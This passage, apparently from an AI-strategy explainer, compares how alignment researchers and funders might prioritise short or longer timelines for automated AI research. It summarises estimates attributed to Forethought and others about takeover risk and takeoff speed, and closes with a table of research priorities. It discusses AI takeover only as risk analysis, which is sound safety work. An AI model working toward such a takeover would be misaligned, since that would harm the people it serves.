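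A wait also gives alignment a small head start if people can use the new model for alignment research straight away. Suppose each model makes research 20% faster than the one before. During a 14-day wait, alignment researchers with the new model would get 16.8 days' worth of work done instead of 14. A 90-day wait would give them an extra 18 days' worth of work. These gains are useful, but they would close only a small gap between the two loops.

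None of these rules provides the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Lifland thinks a year or two wouldn't be enough to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AIs speeding up the research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

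### How much weight to give short timelines

People who don't know when AI will automate its own research have to decide which timeline to prepare for. Forethought compares three scenarios, in which AI research is automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Short timelines are more neglected and carry a higher risk of takeover, so many people assume that their work does the most good if it targets them. Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the rest of the future goes well.

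Its two researchers estimated that, if there is no takeover, the future is worth about 30% to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. The main reason is that a faster takeoff makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 one.

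Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet this standard and should focus on short timelines. It thinks funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because they can't spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. A slower takeoff might also let funders hire large numbers of AI researchers for an extended period.

The estimates are very rough, and the researchers said they could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario first on another day. The estimates also leave out how likely each scenario is. If 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, and a researcher could reduce the risk equally in both, preparing for 2027 is worth about 1.3 times as much (2/1.5), even using the estimate that most favours 2035. The AI Futures Project's new forecast is therefore a good reason for most researchers to prepare for short timelines.

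That favours methods people can use soon. Forethought says that detailed plans based on techniques that are ready now are most valuable on short timelines, while projects that take a long time to produce results are more valuable on longer ones. But it also warns that postponing the slower projects can have a downside. If AI progress turns out to be slow, a field that has spent two years only on urgent work will have less theory to build on or hand over.

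Takeoff speed and companies' willingness to use AI for safety can vary separately, so neither is enough to choose the work:

| Takeoff | AI labour for safety | Work this favours |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Much | Incremental work to make AI researchers trustworthy, and precise problems in theory for them to finish |
| Slow | Little | More human work on a complete solution, and on problems that companies neglect |
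| Fast | Much | Incremental methods, tests and research plans that are ready before takeoff begins |
| Fast | Little | Methods that already work, and efforts to slow AI development; a complete solution only if people have years before takeoff |
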